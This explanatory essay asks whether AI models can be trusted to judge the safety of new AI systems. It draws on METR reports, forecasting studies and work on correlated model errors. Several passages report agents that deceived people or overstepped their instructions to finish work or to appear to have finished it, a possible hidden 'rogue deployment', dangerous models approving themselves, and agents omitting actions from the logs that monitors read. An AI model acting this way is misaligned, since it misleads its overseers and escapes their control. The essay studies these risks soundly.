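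Nobody can check an overall risk judgment like the one in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and combined evidence about what agents can do, how they have misbehaved and how well companies monitor them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. If no rogue deployment ever comes to light, METR may have been right, or everyone may have missed one.

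Experts can also disagree about evidence they have all seen. In its autumn study of Anthropic, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Judgment is also harder to train because there is no answer key. Reinforcement learning works best when software can score each answer, as it can in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

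In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) found a way to test AI on questions where the truth is out of reach and nobody agrees on a method for settling them, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. People can still often agree on whether a particular argument about such a question is good, so the researchers collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety and ethics, rated them by hand, and compared AI models' ratings with their own.

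One text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, so he ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the first premise only reports a belief, and the moral claim comes in with the second. Three experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

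Newer and larger models generally did better at ranking critiques. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error score of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to ranking critiques. The main ranking compares the models with a single human rater, and all the models are now more than a year old.

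### A gap that may be closing

In the spring of 2026, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The evidence included eight open-ended tasks, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

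The evidence had changed somewhat by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. On checkable tasks, METR measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this time doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, shows continued exponential growth.

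In one of the hard-to-score tasks, AI models had to design a new test for AI models, and METR's researchers graded the results. According to Newsroom America, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Yet METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, so a test presumably didn't have to be useful to meet the bar. Models also still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included Cooper and colleagues' dataset as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5.

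A year of progress on one task is too little evidence to predict when the gap will close, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. But the gap could close quickly. If a company starts a seven-year training programme for integrators now, AI may overtake its students before they graduate.

AI systems already have some of the skills that integration needs. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that the agents in its algorithm-development system were good at surveying the literature and combining existing ideas but rarely produced new concepts. AI's mathematical results later that year suggest that AI is already getting better at producing new concepts, and an integrator mainly needs to combine ideas anyway. When a reviewer exposed a flaw, the system often patched the argument instead of trying a different approach. This is more worrying,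 because an integrator must sometimes abandon a reassuring argument.

AI can also do useful alignment research when the goal is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten known faults, including deception and flattery. With about 2,400 training examples, the model's alignment scores came close to those of the version Anthropic released. Published methods for open models use hundreds of times as much data or more. The researchers caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, because they measured only those ten faults. Someone would still have to judge which other faults the model might have and how much they would matter.

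### An adviser like the system under review

A company that asks AI to judge a new model may be using a closely related model, or the new model itself. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking extreme steps to gain long-term power. Even without seeking power, a model would be of little use in a safety review if it tried to make unfinished work look complete.

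Suppose OpenAI thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It consults an independent adviser that approves 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the adviser approves this one, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 82%. Now suppose OpenAI asks the model itself instead, and that a safe model would approve itself 90% of the time while a dangerous one always would. The model's approval would then lower the chance that it is safe from 50% to 47%.

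An AI adviser can mislead people without intending to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do safety experiments and use the results to build a safety case for each new generation of agents. The paper is mainly concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. These tasks include assessing overall safety and deciding which research to pursue. If people reward an agent for assessments that merely seem convincing, the agent will learn their mistakes, which they will be unlikely to notice.

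The paper concedes that human research contains such errors too. A fair test would therefore compare AI assessments with the ones people actually produce, such as Anthropic's flawed February survey of its staff.

### Many advisers with the same errors

If OpenAI, Anthropic and a government regulator all rely on the same AI model, one mistake in that model can mislead all three. Using different models helps less than one might expect.

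In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models came from three companies, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors always moved together.

If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the average squared error by

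(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

as long as they have no constant bias, which averaging can't remove. For three models with r = 0.77, this comes to 0.85, so averaging removes only about 15% of the error. With independent errors it would remove two thirds. Adding more models with the same correlation could never remove more than 23%.

The formula also shows why a large number of AI-written studies may be less reassuring than it looks. If the errors in 1,000 studies have a correlation of 0.1, the studies' average is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI research may produce a large body of evidence like this, in which correlations between errors are hard to spot.

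But Spiro's figure overstates how much the models share the same biases. If two forecasters independently give an event a 50% chance, both will be off by 50 percentage points in the same direction, whatever happens. Some correlation between forecasters' errors is therefore unavoidable when they forecast the same uncertain events. Spiro cites much lower correlations among human forecasters, between 0.1 and 0.3, but these come from other research, and a proper comparison would have humans and models answer the same questions.

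The models were also old and much less accurate than the human forecasters on the site that supplied the questions. But better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI was influencing human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but only as much as expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test could easily have missed a small effect. These forecasters also had little reason to copy AI that was worse than they were, but they have more reason now that AI has probably caught up with the best of them.

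### How people could still use AI advice

Companies could reduce shared errors by using models from several developers, giving them different evidence, and asking one to argue that the new system is dangerous. Taking a vote among the models would lose much of the benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weak models probably lowered the majority's score, and nobody knows in advance which model will be best. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who could tell which answer to trust would have beaten both the majority and the best model. That is a good reason to keep somebody with judgment involved.

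Companies could also test AI advisers on past cases, for example by giving an adviser the papers behind the Reactor Safety Study and seeing whether it objects to the estimate for the control rods. A model may have read about a famous case during training, so it might recall the answer instead of working it out. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as likely to have this problem. The hidden-conflict test suggested earlier for human integrators would avoid it if the cases were newly written.

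AI advisers have an advantage over human integrators because they can be tested on far more cases. If an adviser handles 300 independent cases without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of cases like them. Few human integrators will judge 300 releases in a career. However, the test cases might differ from the next release in some way that matters, and an adviser that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

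The most common reply is that people should keep the final decision. This protects the company only if those people are able and willing to disagree with the AI. Officials could write down their own verdict before they see the AI's, which would make their errors more independent of the AI's and leave a record of how often they changed their minds. They could also follow Cooper and colleagues by concentrating on arguments, and ask the AI for the best objections to each conclusion instead of a verdict. An official may be unable to tell whether the risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but could still recognise that a monitor can't flag an action that the agent left out of its log.
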